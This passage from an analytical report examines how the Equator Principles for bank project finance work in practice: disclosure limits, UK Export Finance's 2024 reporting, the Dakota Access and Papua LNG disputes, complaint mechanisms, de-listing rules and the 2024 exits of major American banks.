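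The missing names matter for the argument over fossil fuels. The association calculated that 83% of the 403 named power deals were for renewable energy, and wrote that the data showed "a very strong focus" on it. But the share among all 632 power deals could be anywhere from 53%, if none of the unnamed deals were for renewables, to 89%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the owner of a disputed coal plant has more reason to refuse consent than the owner of a solar farm, so 83% is more likely to be too high than too low.

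The total number of deals is also hard to interpret. Signatories reported 1,336 project finance deals and corporate loans in 2022, but a project with six signatory lenders can count six times. Equator Principles later reported that deals rose by 25% in 2024 and took this as a sign of the scheme's "growing adoption and influence". Many banks, particularly American ones, left the scheme that year, so the rise may reflect the amount of project lending more than the scheme's growth.

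### A worked example: UK Export Finance in 2024

UK Export Finance, the British government's export credit agency, supported seven deals under the Principles in 2024, according to a table in its report *UKEF's implementation of the Equator Principles* (2025).

| Project | Country | Product | Grade | Project review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotton Mill | United Kingdom | Corporate loan | A | Yes |
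| Kalyon solar project | Türkiye | Corporate loan | A | Yes |
| Project Trinity offshore wind farm | Taiwan | Project finance | A | Yes |
| Electric battery gigafactory | United Kingdom | Project finance | B | Yes |
| Incatuk agricultural development | Cameroon | Corporate loan | B | No |
| NT35 electricity substations | Iraq | Corporate loan | B | No |
| Camama-Viana road | Angola | Corporate loan | B | No |

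This is a good report by the scheme's standards. The agency named all five corporate loans, though Annex B only encourages this, and put each project's grade next to its name. The Equator Principles page for the following year, *UK Export Finance (2025)*, lists names and grade counts in separate tables, so a reader often can't match them. The agency also reported that its environmental and social team had the equivalent of 16 full-time staff, who check projects themselves and manage outside consultants.

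A reader can check compliance with one rule directly. Principle 7 requires a project review for every Category A project, and all three had one. Of the four Category B projects, only the British factory, in a Designated Country, had one. The farm in Cameroon, the substations in Iraq and the road in Angola, all outside the Designated Countries, had none.

That isn't evidence of a breach. Principle 7 requires a review of Category B projects only "as appropriate", and a bank may take into account checks that a development bank or another export credit agency has already made. The agency's own specialists may also have judged the risks small. But the report gives no reasons, so a reader cannot tell which explanation applies, or whether a more cautious lender would have graded the road as Category A.

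The report leaves out much of what an outsider would most like to know. It covers only deals that closed, so it omits projects the agency refused and developers who gave up after hearing the conditions. It also omits the consultants' findings and the action plans, which would show how far each project fell short of the standards when the agency agreed to support it.

Breaches are missing for a different reason. Annex B requires banks to report only on deals that closed during the year. If a developer signed a loan in 2019 and broke its resettlement covenant in 2024, the bank could leave the breach out of every annual report and still meet the reporting rules. Monitoring under Principle 9 produces the information a critic would need, but that information goes to the lenders.

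The information also comes late. The agency published its 2024 report on 27 June 2025, so a deal that closed in early January 2024 would first have appeared there almost 18 months later. By then the builder may have drawn several payments, and the lenders' leverage would already be falling.

UK Export Finance is probably more open than most signatories because it is a public body. Its policy goes beyond the Principles by providing for public reporting on Category B cases after it has given its support. Readers will probably learn less from a private bank's report.

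### How disclosure grew

Banks had no duty to report until the 2006 revision added Principle 10, which required each bank to publish the number of deals it had "screened", their grades and some information on how it applied the Principles. A breakdown by industry or region was optional. BankTrack attacked the results in a 2007 report, *The Silence of the Banks*.

In January 2010 more than a hundred organisations asked the signatories to publish the name of every project, to tell borrowers to do the same, and to have a third party verify the banks' reporting. That July the signatories adopted governance rules that allowed them to de-list a bank for not reporting, but they did not change what the reports had to contain. BankTrack complained in *New rules for Equator Principles, but no new commitments from banks* (2010) that banks still had to do little more than count their deals and write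 "a few lines on implementation".

Geelen and Brightwell (2018), who worked for BankTrack, described the new reporting requirements in the 2013 version of the Principles. Banks had to break down their deals by industry, region and type of country, state whether a project review had taken place, and name project finance deals if the client consented. The 2020 version, EP4, kept this structure.

The reporting rules may have become weaker in one respect. A bank that counted every deal it had screened in 2006 would have included some that it later refused, whereas EP4 requires banks to report only deals that closed. Readers could have compared the number screened with the number financed, although the 2006 text did not require banks to report the second figure and few would have welcomed the comparison. A count of screened deals is still one of the few figures that could show, without identifying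 a client, that the Principles had stopped any deals.

For several years, project names were hard to use even when banks published them. According to BankTrack, the official website was not searchable, so nobody could look up a project and see all of its lenders, and the data disappeared after two years. In 2020 BankTrack built its own searchable database, with projects going back to 2014. To track the banks' reporting, it also published a table of how many names each bank had reported (BankTrack, 2020).

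The association published its own database in 2021, covering projects from 2020 onwards. Visitors to the Equator Principles' *EPFI Reporting Database* can now sort and filter the reports by deal type, grade and project name. BankTrack welcomed the change but still calls project naming "patchy". As with earlier concessions, the signatories adopted a milder form of what campaigners had asked for, but this time only after the campaigners had built a database themselves.

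### What the office checks

The Office of the Equator Principles checks that a bank submitted its report in line with the scheme's rules and that the report has the minimum contents. It then confirms that the bank has complied with its reporting commitment. A reader could mistake this for confirmation that the bank has complied with the Principles.

The office states in its disclaimer that it "does not carry out any form of assurance or verification" of the data, or of how signatories apply the Principles. It publishes the reports as the banks provide them, doesn't guarantee that they are accurate or complete, and accepts no liability for losses from their use.

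Outsiders can spot some reporting errors. UK Export Finance put Iraq in the Asia Pacific region in its 2024 report, although Annex B has a region for the Middle East. In BankTrack's table, some banks have named more than 100% of their project finance deals, probably because they included the names of other types of deal, according to BankTrack's *Equator Principles Financial Institutions' reporting requirements* (2023). Mistakes like these do little harm and matter only because the same check would miss a wrong grade or a missing deal, and nobody outside the bank would have the information to notice.

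The office is too small to do much more. In 2022 the equivalent of 1.75 full-time staff handled reports from 138 signatories, along with enquiries, the website and applications from new members. Checking one deal properly would mean reading the impact assessment, the consultant's report and the loan covenants, all of which can be long, and the bank would have to hand over confidential files. The signatories have never given the office the money or the authority to do this.

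### What the bank review adds

Full signatories must now undergo a bank review at least every three years. The Equator Principles Association describes it as a check that the bank's management procedures, roles and responsibilities meet the requirements of each of the ten Principles. The reviewer works from a sample of deals, and the bank includes a summary in that year's report. Probationary signatories go through the same process.

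The requirement probably dates from 2023 or 2024, since the association's list of annual reporting duties for 2022 does not mention a bank review and UK Export Finance began its review in September 2024. ERM had recommended in 2018 that banks report on internal or external audits of how they applied the Principles, about every five years. The association left this out of EP4 in 2019 and said that external validation of the banks' reports was "not under consideration at this time". When the signatories adopted the requirement, they chose a shorter interval than ERM had proposed.

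"Independent" here can mean independent of the team that applies the Principles. Neither UK Export Finance nor EIFO, Denmark's export credit agency, had to hire an outside firm. UK Export Finance used its own internal audit division. EIFO used its compliance department, which is separate from the environmental and social team, according to its *Equator Principles Report 2025*.

UK Export Finance published a two-paragraph summary of its audit, with more detail on the sample than on the findings. Its auditors compared ten deals completed between September 2023 and August 2024, seven in Category A and three in Category B, with the scheme's criteria for bank reviews and found no gaps. The summary doesn't name the deals.

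This is closer to an internal audit than to the audit of a company's accounts, in which an outside firm signs an opinion that shareholders can rely on. Its one advantage is that an internal auditor can read the confidential loan files that banks have always refused to show outsiders, and may find that a colleague skipped a consultation or graded a project too leniently. But the auditor works for the bank, the bank writes the public summary, and the review covers the bank's procedures rather than conditions at the project. If the paperwork for a resettlement site is complete but the houses leak, a bank review might well find nothing wrong. Even the chemical industry's certification, which is stricter in that outsiders carry it out, had no clear effect on emissions.

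The review would be more useful to outsiders if banks published which deals the reviewer sampled and what the reviewer found in each, at least where the client had already agreed to be named. UK Export Finance has named the Camama-Viana road, and that deal closed in 2024, so it may have been one of the ten deals. But outsiders can't find out whether the auditors looked at the decision that left it without a project review.

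## What happens when a signatory finances a disputed project?

People who live near a harmful project may know it broke the rules even when the bank's reports don't show it, but the Equator Principles have no body to act on their complaints. Two disputes show what people have done instead. In 2016 signatories lent to the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States despite the objections of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. Since December 2025 campaigners have been trying to keep signatories out of Papua LNG, a gas project in Papua New Guinea.

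### The Dakota Access loan

The Dakota Access Pipeline runs 1,172 miles underground from the Bakken oil fields of North Dakota to a terminal at Patoka, Illinois. In August 2016, seventeen banks agreed to lend US$2.5 billion for it and a connecting line to Texas. By Greep's count, 14 of them had signed the Equator Principles.

The route passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, about half a mile upstream of the Standing Rock reservation. The tribe draws its drinking water from the river and feared a leak. It also said that construction would destroy burial grounds and other sacred sites, and that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the crossing, had not consulted it properly. The developers had considered a route near Bismarck and dropped it, partly because of the risk to the city's water supply. The tribe sued the Corps in July 2016, and thousands of people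 joined a protest camp near the crossing.

The United States is a Designated Country, so the banks had less to check than they would have had in Honduras or Papua New Guinea. Under the version then in force, Equator Principles (2013), a pipeline that followed American law met four of the ten Principles, including the one on consultation. The IFC's standard on Indigenous consent did not apply. The banks could therefore rely on the government's permits as evidence that the consultation had been adequate, although that was one of the points the tribe disputed.

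In March 2020 a federal judge ruled that one of those permits was seriously flawed because the Corps had not prepared a full environmental impact statement before approving the crossing. In July he ordered the pipeline to shut down, but an appeals court blocked the shutdown and the oil kept flowing. The ruling was against the Corps, so it is not a finding that any bank broke the Principles. But banks that rely on a rich country's permits are relying on those permits being lawful, and it took a court nearly four years to decide that this one wasn't.

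In November 2016 campaign groups asked the Equator Principles Association to help halt the funding, but it had no power over a member's loan. ING, DNB of Norway and BNP Paribas, each acting alone, then sold their shares of the loan in March and April 2017. ING sold after meeting the tribe's representatives. ING and BNP Paribas had each held US$120 million, together just under a tenth of the loan.

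These sales took the three banks out of the dispute but took no money from the pipeline, because the borrower then owed the buyers instead. They may have left the tribe worse off, since the banks most willing to listen to it no longer had a say in the syndicate. Construction was nearly finished by then, and the pipeline began commercial service on 1 June.

### How the dispute reached the rules

The protests hurt the banks' reputations. In June 2017 ten signatories wrote to the scheme's secretariat about its rules for Designated Countries and asked it to ensure that "lessons are learned" from the pipeline. BankTrack called the letter the first public sign of discord among the roughly 90 signatories (quoted in Backer, 2017, *A good step step forward but far enough*). In a joint letter, Accountability Counsel (2018) and other groups attributed the ten banks' request to the pipeline and the damage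 it had done to the reputations of the lenders and the scheme.

Meanwhile BankTrack and a coalition of campaign groups and Indigenous organisations ran a campaign called "Equator Banks, Act!". They wanted the signatories to agree at their 2017 annual meeting in Brazil to end finance for new fossil fuel projects and protect Indigenous rights. The signatories agreed only to revise the Principles. Greep doubts there would have been a revision without the campaign.

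The June 2019 draft of EP4 offered two options on Indigenous consent. In a joint letter published by the University of Colorado, campaigners preferred the option requiring developers to show that Indigenous people had agreed. They still thought both options would apply to too few projects to protect many people. The signatories settled on an evaluation by an independent consultant. The table compares how the two versions treat a pipeline in the United States.

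| Question | 2013 version | EP4 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum standard? | American law | American law, but banks must consider using the IFC's standards for particular risks |
| How does the project meet the Principles on assessment, plans, consultation and complaints? | Automatically, if it follows American law | The bank checks each one |
| Who examines the consultation with Indigenous people? | The American authorities, under American law | An independent consultant also compares it with Performance Standard 7 |
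| Must the bank refuse the loan if Indigenous people object? | No | Not explicitly |

Under EP4, the seventeen banks would have had a consultant's report on the tribe's objections before they lent, but they might still have lent. Performance Standard 7 calls for consent only in certain circumstances, and the pipeline ran just outside the reservation, so the developer could have argued that it did not need the tribe's consent. The tribe could have pointed to its nineteenth-century treaties and to the sacred sites, and the banks would have had to decide who was right.

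Greep thinks EP4 is unlikely to stop signatories from financing another project like the Dakota Access pipeline. That seems right for a bank that wants the deal, but a hesitant bank would now have an expert's report to cite when refusing.

EP4 also left banks exposed to changes in host-country law. In June 2020, four months before EP4 took effect, a presidential order let American agencies waive or bypass environmental review when approving infrastructure. Greep pointed out that a bank relying on the loosened rules would still technically comply with the Principles. BankTrack and 27 other organisations asked the association to hold projects in every country to the IFC's standards during the pandemic. The United States is still a Designated Country.

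### The dispute over a central complaints procedure

The Standing Rock Sioux could at least sue the Army Corps of Engineers in an American court. Some communities cannot rely on their courts, and the Equator Principles have no process for ruling on complaints against signatories.

BankTrack's *Complaint regarding Equator Principles Association failings in UN Guiding Principles implementation* (2023) cites the Agua Zarca dam in Honduras as an example. The dam received finance under the Principles in 2014, although the affected Indigenous communities had not consented and Tomás García, an activist who opposed it, had already been killed. FMO, a Dutch development bank and signatory, withdrew only after further killings, including that of the Indigenous leader Berta Cáceres. Honduras was not a Designated Country, so the IFC's stricter standards applied to the dam from the start.

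In August 2019, while the signatories were revising the Principles, 79 organisations asked them to set up a central, independent grievance mechanism. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *79 organisations call on Equator Principles Association to develop a grievance mechanism*, the organisations accepted that this would be difficult to finish during the revision, and asked for a formal process to begin alongside the launch of the revised Principles, EP4. The association left the proposal out of EP4 and gave it to a working group.

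In July 2022 the association's chair, Amit Puri, said it was no longer considering the idea. According to BankTrack, he was concerned that the necessary consensus would be hard to get. A two-thirds majority can change the Principles, so he may have been worried less about losing a vote than about what the outvoted banks would do.

Both sides appeal to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard that is widely accepted but not legally binding. Under Principle 30, industry schemes based on human rights standards should ensure that effective grievance mechanisms are available. According to the commentary, people should be able to raise concerns when they believe "the commitments in question have not been met", and individual members, the scheme, or both may run the mechanisms.

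The signatories could comply with Principle 30 through a central procedure, or if every bank ran an effective channel for complaints about its own conduct. BankTrack prefers a central procedure because it would be more straightforward.

After BankTrack complained to the UN in April 2023, a UN working group on business and human rights and the UN's expert on the right to development took up the case. BankTrack's *UN experts warn banking sector's Equator Principles on lack of accountability* (2024) reports that they wrote to Equator Principles Limited on 28 June 2024, expressing concern at its refusal to create a central mechanism and warning that projects could have "serious and irreversible human rights impacts".

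The signatories' Steering Committee says it received the letter on 28 July. The experts almost certainly sent it in June, because the UN keeps such letters confidential for 60 days and published this one on 27 August, 60 days after 28 June.

The company's chief executive, Max Griffin, replied on 30 July without promising a mechanism. On 30 September, the Steering Committee wrote to BankTrack that it considers the signatories to be meeting their obligations already, mainly because they expect every project they finance to have its own grievance mechanism (Equator Principles, 2024). The committee had published tools for improving these mechanisms in 2022, with advice from Shift, a human rights organisation.

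This reply does not address complaints about the banks. A farmer can use a project's grievance mechanism to report that the developer has not paid for her land, but not to report that a bank approved the loan without checking, because the banks are not party to these mechanisms. Many projects may not have a mechanism at all, since BankTrack's 2020 study found evidence of one at only 17 of 37 projects.

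The committee's second argument is that banks "may have" complaint channels of their own. That would satisfy Principle 30 if every bank had an effective one, but the Equator Principles don't require this. The law firm Equity Generation Lawyers (2025) reports that Aboriginal landowners took a grievance about a gas project run by the Australian company Santos to four Australian signatories. Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac engaged with the issues to some extent. ANZ declined to accept the grievance more than a year after the landowners filed it, and the only reason it gave was that Santos had not given permission. If clients can block complaints about their own projects, they will presumably block the most serious ones.

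The committee also pointed out that the scheme's office puts complainants in touch with the bank concerned. This is more than the scheme offered under its 2022 rules, but the bank still decides complaints about its own conduct.

By then BankTrack had opened its own complaints channel, on 4 June 2023, the scheme's twentieth anniversary, partly to embarrass the signatories into setting up theirs. *As a 20th anniversary gift, we've made the Equator Principles a complaints* describes how it works. People affected by a project submit a complaint online, and BankTrack reviews it, sends it to the scheme and to all the signatories financing the project, and may publish it. BankTrack cannot require anybody to respond, and banks are unlikely to accept it as a neutral judge because it campaigns against many of the projects concerned.

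### Papua LNG, a complaint made before the loan

The first complaint came in December 2025. Papua LNG would extract gas in Papua New Guinea's Gulf Province and send it through a 320-kilometre pipeline, mostly for export to Asia. TotalEnergies leads the project, with ExxonMobil, Santos and the Japanese company ENEOS as partners. The project's website puts the cost at US$10 billion, and press estimates go up to US$18 billion. The partners originally planned to take their final investment decision in 2020 but have not yet done so.

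Six groups filed the complaint, including CELCOR, an environmental law centre in Papua New Guinea. They named the Japanese bank MUFG, which is reportedly the project's financial adviser, and any other signatory that takes part. Jubilee Australia's *Complaint to Equator Principles Limited regarding the Papua LNG project* (2025) alleges that the project falls short of six of the ten Principles. The groups asked the scheme to investigate, and asked signatories to delay financing decisions until the investigation was finished. They also asked the scheme to keep MUFG out of the process, because MUFG leads the scheme's training of other signatories.

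The groups' central claim is that people cannot give informed consent to a gas pipeline if they do not know what it could do to their river. The project may affect 12,700 people, most of them Indigenous, and the groups found no plain-language material explaining its risks.

TotalEnergies responded in January 2026 with *Papua LNG*, which commits the project to the Principles and the IFC's standards. The company says it is surprised to receive such claims before the investment decision. An independent consultant is already reviewing the project for its future lenders. The company describes a five-stage consent process, still under way, in which third-party lawyers advise the communities. It has also commissioned a climate risk assessment and a second human rights assessment.

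The complainants replied through Jubilee Australia (2026) that TotalEnergies had published neither of these assessments, so outsiders could not check them. They also infer from a 2019 project document that TotalEnergies hires the lawyers who advise the communities. TotalEnergies describes the people it will have to move as a small group of families who arrived recently. The complainants say that 42 people have lived in the hamlet since 2020 and do not appear in the project's list of consultation activities.

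TotalEnergies has a reasonable point about timing, because the Principles work through conditions that a lender sets, and no lender has set any yet. Under EP4, a bank that only advises on a project has to tell its client about the Principles and ask whether it intends to follow them. TotalEnergies has publicly said that it does, so the public record shows no clear breach by MUFG. The complainants answer that consent has to come before the investment decision, and that an investigation after the loan would be too late. The Dakota Access case supports them, because the three banks that sold their shares did so when the pipeline was almost built.

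The scheme did not rule on any of these arguments. BankTrack's *Equator Principles' failure to consider Papua LNG complaint reinforces need for accountability* (2026) reports that a representative said the scheme could not handle complaints linked to financial services. The only action it disclosed was forwarding the complaint to "the respective EPFI", which the complainants take to mean MUFG, the bank they had asked the scheme to keep out of the process.

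The complainants say that MUFG itself has not engaged with them. In an earlier general statement on gas projects, MUFG wrote that it identifies environmental and social risks under the Principles and confirms what borrowers do to reduce them. The statement doesn't address any of the allegations about Papua LNG.

### How far the complaint caused the refusals

The scheme took no further action, but individual banks responded. By June 2026, 27 of the 127 signatories BankTrack counted had ruled out direct finance for Papua LNG, 14 of them since the complaint. Market Forces' *Almost 30 banks turn their back on TotalEnergies' Papua LNG project* (2026) gives enough detail to divide the 27 into groups.

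| Signatories | Number | Relation to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Crédit Agricole, BNP Paribas, the four big Australian banks and five others | 11 | Refused before it |
| ING, Rabobank, Standard Bank and nine others | 12 | Refused in written replies to the complainants, by February 2026 |
| BNDE and CIFI | 2 | Joined the list between February and June 2026 |
| Bpifrance and UK Export Finance | 2 | Gave no substantive reply; on the list because their existing policies rule out the project |

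The complaint can therefore explain at most 14 of the 27 refusals. It cannot explain Crédit Agricole's, which probably mattered most. The bank was the project's lead financial adviser until 2024, when it withdrew after learning of environmental and human rights concerns.

Refusals came faster after the complaint, which suggests that it had some effect. BankTrack's *13 banks will not finance Papua LNG* (2025) shows that 13 institutions, including some non-signatories, had refused by February 2025. The total had risen only to 15 when the groups filed their complaint ten months later, but another 12 refused within about two months of the filing. The Post-Courier (2026), a newspaper in Papua New Guinea, received copies of the correspondence, so the evidence for the refusals does not rest only on the campaigners' word.

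However, the groups had also written to the banks to ask for their position, so some banks may have been stating a decision they had already made or had never needed to make. NWB Bank lends mainly to Dutch public bodies and was unlikely to finance a gas field in the Pacific. CIFI invests in Latin American infrastructure. ING, Standard Bank and Germany's KfW IPEX-Bank are more plausible lenders, but it isn't public whether MUFG had approached any of them. The complainants cite TotalEnergies as saying that MUFG had been in contact with seven export credit agencies and more than 30 commercial banks. A list of those institutions would show how many of the 14 refusals came from potential lenders.

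A public refusal can matter even if the bank was never going to lend, because joining the loan later would embarrass the bank, and hesitant lenders can see that others have stayed away. The campaigners clearly hope for this effect, but nobody has measured it.

The refusals also cover only direct finance for this project. A bank on the list can still make a general loan to TotalEnergies, as signatories did to Gazprom, unless its other policies prevent it. According to Mongabay's *Banks decline to finance LNG project in Papua New Guinea* (2026), TotalEnergies says the project will go ahead as planned despite the refusals. The investment decision has been delayed repeatedly, most recently in 2025, but the delays could be due to rising costs rather than reluctant lenders.

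### Which sanctions have operated

The scheme's own sanction, de-listing, played no part in either case. None of the 14 signatories that lent to Dakota Access lost its membership over the pipeline, and the scheme has not investigated MUFG. The pressure on banks came from outside the scheme or from the banks' own decisions.

Publicity has had the widest effect. It pushed ten signatories to ask for changes to the rules and helped bring about EP4, and BankTrack's complaints channel has no other way to put pressure on banks. Publicity seems to work best on banks whose customers and governments already care about the issue. European and Australian lenders make up most of the 27 refusals, while MUFG, which also lent to Dakota Access, went on to advise on Papua LNG.

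Refusing a loan is a stronger sanction than selling one because it can deprive a project of money before it is built. But refusal stops the project only if too few other lenders remain. A hundred signatories have not ruled out financing Papua LNG, and lenders outside the scheme could also fund it, as could the project's partners with their own money.

Complaints to other bodies have produced replies but not remedies. BankTrack's *Bank Human Rights Complaints Channels* lists several options, including the UN's human rights experts, development banks' own complaint offices and the National Contact Points, which are government offices that handle complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. National Contact Points can offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but they cannot fine a bank or order it to compensate anyone. The scheme replied twice to the UN experts'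 letter but did not set up a complaints procedure.

BankTrack counts at least five formal human rights complaints against MUFG since 2023. The bank is still in charge of training the other signatories to apply the Principles.

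## What happens when banks stay outside or leave?

Signing is voluntary, so the scheme's threats matter only to banks that want to stay on the list. At least 17 signatories have left by choice since the start of 2023, including four of the largest American banks. Many other lenders never joined, and some members do little beyond filing an annual report.

### Signatories that do the minimum

Until July 2010 the scheme had no formal procedure for removing a bank. The rules it adopted that month allowed removal only for failing to report or failing to pay the annual fee. BankTrack was disappointed because it wanted the association to examine how a bank had applied the Principles to actual deals, and to let complaints from people near a project trigger a review. The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) kept the same two grounds, with a shorter timetable for missing reports.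 The 2010 steps in the table come from 3BL Media.

| Step | 2010 rules | 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| First written reminder | After 12 months without a report | One month after the bank misses its deadline |
| Final reminder | Three months later, when the scheme also names the bank publicly | Two months after the deadline, with a copy to the bank's chief executive |
| Removal | After three more months | Four months after the deadline, or three for a bank with several recent warnings |

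The later timetable omits public naming, probably the step a bank would have minded most. A bank that lost its place could rejoin by adopting the Principles again.

The 2022 rules also required each signatory to take all appropriate steps to comply with the Principles, but they set no penalty for failing to do so. Neither set of rules allowed the association to remove a bank over a project.

In May 2019 somebody published a fake EP4 on a website that imitated the association's. According to Resources Review, it contained an eleventh principle under which the association would expel banks that repeatedly financed projects in breach of the rules. A notice announced that Mizuho, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui had lost their membership over three coal plants in Vietnam and Indonesia. The text appears as *Equator Principles 4 Released* (2019) on the website of the Yes Men, an activist group known for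 impersonating companies. The association said the document was false, and the real EP4 had no such principle.

It is hard to say how many banks have been removed for not reporting. In 2022, 14 institutions joined, two left by choice and the total rose by 12, so none was removed that year. The two that left had stopped offering the kinds of finance the Principles cover. But late reports were not rare. When BankTrack checked in December 2015, 10 of the 77 signatories that had to report on 2014 were not up to date.

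Attendance at the annual meeting is another rough measure of effort. The number of signatories taking part fell from 110 in 2022 to 60 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The 2022 figure includes online attendance, which may explain much of the fall.

### Lenders that never signed

In the banks' theory, the scheme can work with some lenders outside it, as long as a developer cannot fill a syndicate without a signatory. Suppose the developer of the invented dam needs US$600 million, and lenders outside the scheme would supply US$450 million on easier terms. If each signatory lends at most US$100 million, the developer still needs two of them, and they can insist on IFC standards for the whole dam.

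If one large signatory then leaves and relaxes its terms, the outsiders can supply US$550 million, and the developer needs only one signatory. If another does the same, the outsiders can supply US$650 million and the developer needs none. The scheme could therefore lose several members with little effect on projects, then lose its influence over a whole class of projects when one more leaves. This depends heavily on whether the banks that leave relax their terms.

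The most important banks that have not signed include the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, which finance projects in many poorer countries. Some smaller Chinese lenders have signed, including Chongqing Rural Commercial Bank and, according to Equator Principles, the Bank of Huzhou, a local bank in Zhejiang province. China's Green Credit Guidelines still apply to the Chinese non-signatories.

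Developers can also raise money without a bank loan. Private credit funds lend investors' money directly, and few rules stop them from financing a project that banks have refused. Some non-banks have joined the scheme, including Samsung Life Insurance in 2022. Bonds are a bigger gap because the Principles do not cover them, so a signatory can help a developer sell bonds for a pipeline without applying the Principles.

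A developer can also escape the Principles after construction, because they apply to a refinancing only if the project is not yet complete. Once the dam is finished, the developer could repay the six signatories with a new loan. The new lenders, even if they were signatories themselves, would have no duty under the Principles to keep the covenants on resettlement.

There is little evidence about who lends after a signatory refuses, because bankers rarely name the projects they turned down. In the best-documented disputes, other signatories were among the lenders willing to go ahead. Calyon stayed with the Orion pulp mill when ING withdrew, and MUFG is reportedly advising Papua LNG after Crédit Agricole gave up that role. Only three of the seventeen banks behind the Dakota Access loan were outside the scheme. So a developer that loses one signatory may be able to replace it with another instead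 of turning to a Chinese state bank.

Signatories do not seem to lose business overall, since Eisenbach and colleagues found that they gained market share. Mizuho, a Japanese signatory, goes further in *Management and future development of the Equator Principles Limited*, saying that applying the Principles is an important competitive factor in becoming the lead arranger of a project loan. Mizuho has an interest in believing this and gives no figures.

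The number of deals signatories report has also grown, from 1,659 of all types in 2022 to 1,838 at the latest count in Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*, even though several of the biggest American lenders left in between. Signatories could still be losing particular projects while the total rises. A bank could gain ten solar farm deals and lose one coal plant deal to a non-signatory, and only its total would be public.

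### The new rules of January 2024

In January 2024 Equator Principles Limited, a British company, replaced the old association, and existing members had to become signatories under new rules. Until then a bank had stayed a member unless it resigned or stopped reporting or paying, but now each bank had to decide whether to sign.

The new Signatory Rules also made it harder to join. Under the 2022 rules, the secretariat checked an applicant's paperwork, the chair normally signed the agreement, and the bank became a member with the right to use the logo. According to Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory*, the Steering Committee now considers applications once a quarter and may want evidence that the applicant really finances projects. The 18-month probation that follows requires training and a full report as well as the bank review.

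A financial group must now also sign as a whole, which the 2022 rules only encouraged. Otherwise, a group could join through one small subsidiary and lend as it liked through the rest. A subsidiary can still sign alone if it has its own brand and operates independently.

These changes partly address the old complaint that a bank could sign and then do nothing. They also give members a reason to hesitate before leaving, since a returning bank would presumably have to go through probation.

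FMO, the Dutch development bank that had withdrawn from the Agua Zarca dam in Honduras, was one of the first to leave. FMO (2024) called the legal change a logical moment to reassess its membership, which dated from 2005. It also said it was leaving because European and national regulation increasingly overlapped with voluntary commitments, and because it wanted to concentrate on common standards with other European development banks. FMO said it would keep applying the IFC's standards to its higher-risk deals, including corporate loans, so in that respect its policy goes further than the Principles. Its exit shows that a bank could have reasons to leave that were unrelated to American politics.

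### Four American banks leave

On 5 March 2024, the scheme's website no longer listed JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America or Wells Fargo. The table shows what their spokespeople told Reuters, which reported the departures (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024).

| Bank | Signed | Stated reason | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | June 2003 | The scheme's restructuring | Its commitment to best practice in judging project risks has not changed |
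| Bank of America | April 2004 | No direct reason; it pointed to a policy that refers to making its own risk decisions | The Principles' objectives stay in its risk policy |
| Wells Fargo | July 2005 | The scheme's restructuring | It will consider the Principles "where we deem appropriate" |
| JPMorgan Chase | December 2006 | Its own experts and processes make membership unnecessary | Its in-house standards will stay aligned with the Principles |

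JPMorgan's promise is stronger than Wells Fargo's because it could be tested by comparing the bank's standards with EP4, while Wells Fargo's leaves the bank free to ignore the Principles on any project. Richard Brooks of the environmental group Stand.earth said the banks had abandoned "a bare minimum set of standards which banks themselves have set".

Citi must have known the restructuring was coming. It had helped draft the Principles and supplied the association's first chair in 2010. In November 2022 it represented North America on the Steering Committee while the association was preparing the new legal structure. Citi may have disliked the final terms, but it did not say publicly which ones it objected to.

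The other explanation is political. Republican politicians had been suggesting that banks which joined environmental initiatives might be breaking antitrust law, and several financial companies had already left such groups. Saldinger (2024), in *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*, also reported the exits against this background. JPMorgan's spokesperson added that the bank keeps its autonomy and is "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". A bank might say this to show that it was not acting jointly with its competitors, or because it thought it had outgrown the scheme.

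Both explanations are probably partly right. The new rules made every member decide at the same time, which explains the timing of the exits. They explain less well why four of the largest American banks made the same decision. The membership fee is too small to have mattered much. For an American bank in 2024, the risk of a politician's letter or a lawsuit was probably a larger deterrent to signing.

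The exits also count against the theory of moral entrapment, because all four banks had been members for more than 17 years. Haack and colleagues could reply that the banks still felt they had to promise to keep the standards, so the Principles must have meant something to them.

### Why signatories cannot agree to refuse a project

The Equator Principles Association answers antitrust accusations with a policy it publishes alongside the Principles. Under it, each signatory decides for itself whom to lend to, on what terms, and how to apply the Principles to a deal. Signatories must not share competitively sensitive information, and nobody may propose or contemplate a collective boycott of a client, sector or project.

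This goes further than the competition clause in the 2022 rules, which dealt mainly with price-fixing, sharing out markets and excluding competitors, and did not mention client boycotts. The newer wording fits the accusation American politicians were making, though the scheme has not said that this is why it changed.

The policy limits enforcement. If one of the six banks refuses to lend because it concludes that the dam's developer will never rehouse the villagers, it cannot ask the other five to refuse too. It may not even be able to tell them why it withdrew, if the reason would reveal commercially sensitive information about the client. Each of the others has to discover the problem for itself, and the developer can keep asking banks until one agrees.

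Expelling a bank over a project would also be risky under competition law. If the members voted out a bank because it had financed a coal plant, the plant's owner could argue that the vote was meant to deter other banks from financing it. A ban on coal would be even easier to attack, as a boycott of a sector. The scheme has had other reasons for refusing such a ban, but competition law makes a reversal unlikely.

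The scheme could do more without breaching competition law. An independent reviewer could examine a closed deal and publish whether the bank had checked the consultation, without any bank learning a competitor's plans or agreeing to refuse a client. King and Lenox recommended outside enforcement partly for this reason. The signatories could also adopt ERM's proposal on project names.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

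Another voluntary scheme did much worse under the same political pressure. Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 and pledged to cut the emissions linked to their lending to net zero. Goldman Sachs announced its departure on 6 December 2024, and five more big American banks had followed by mid-January, when four of Canada's largest lenders also left (Reuters, *Canadian banks quit global climate coalition*, 2025). Barclays and UBS left later (finews.asia, *Founding Member UBS Withdraws From NZBA*).

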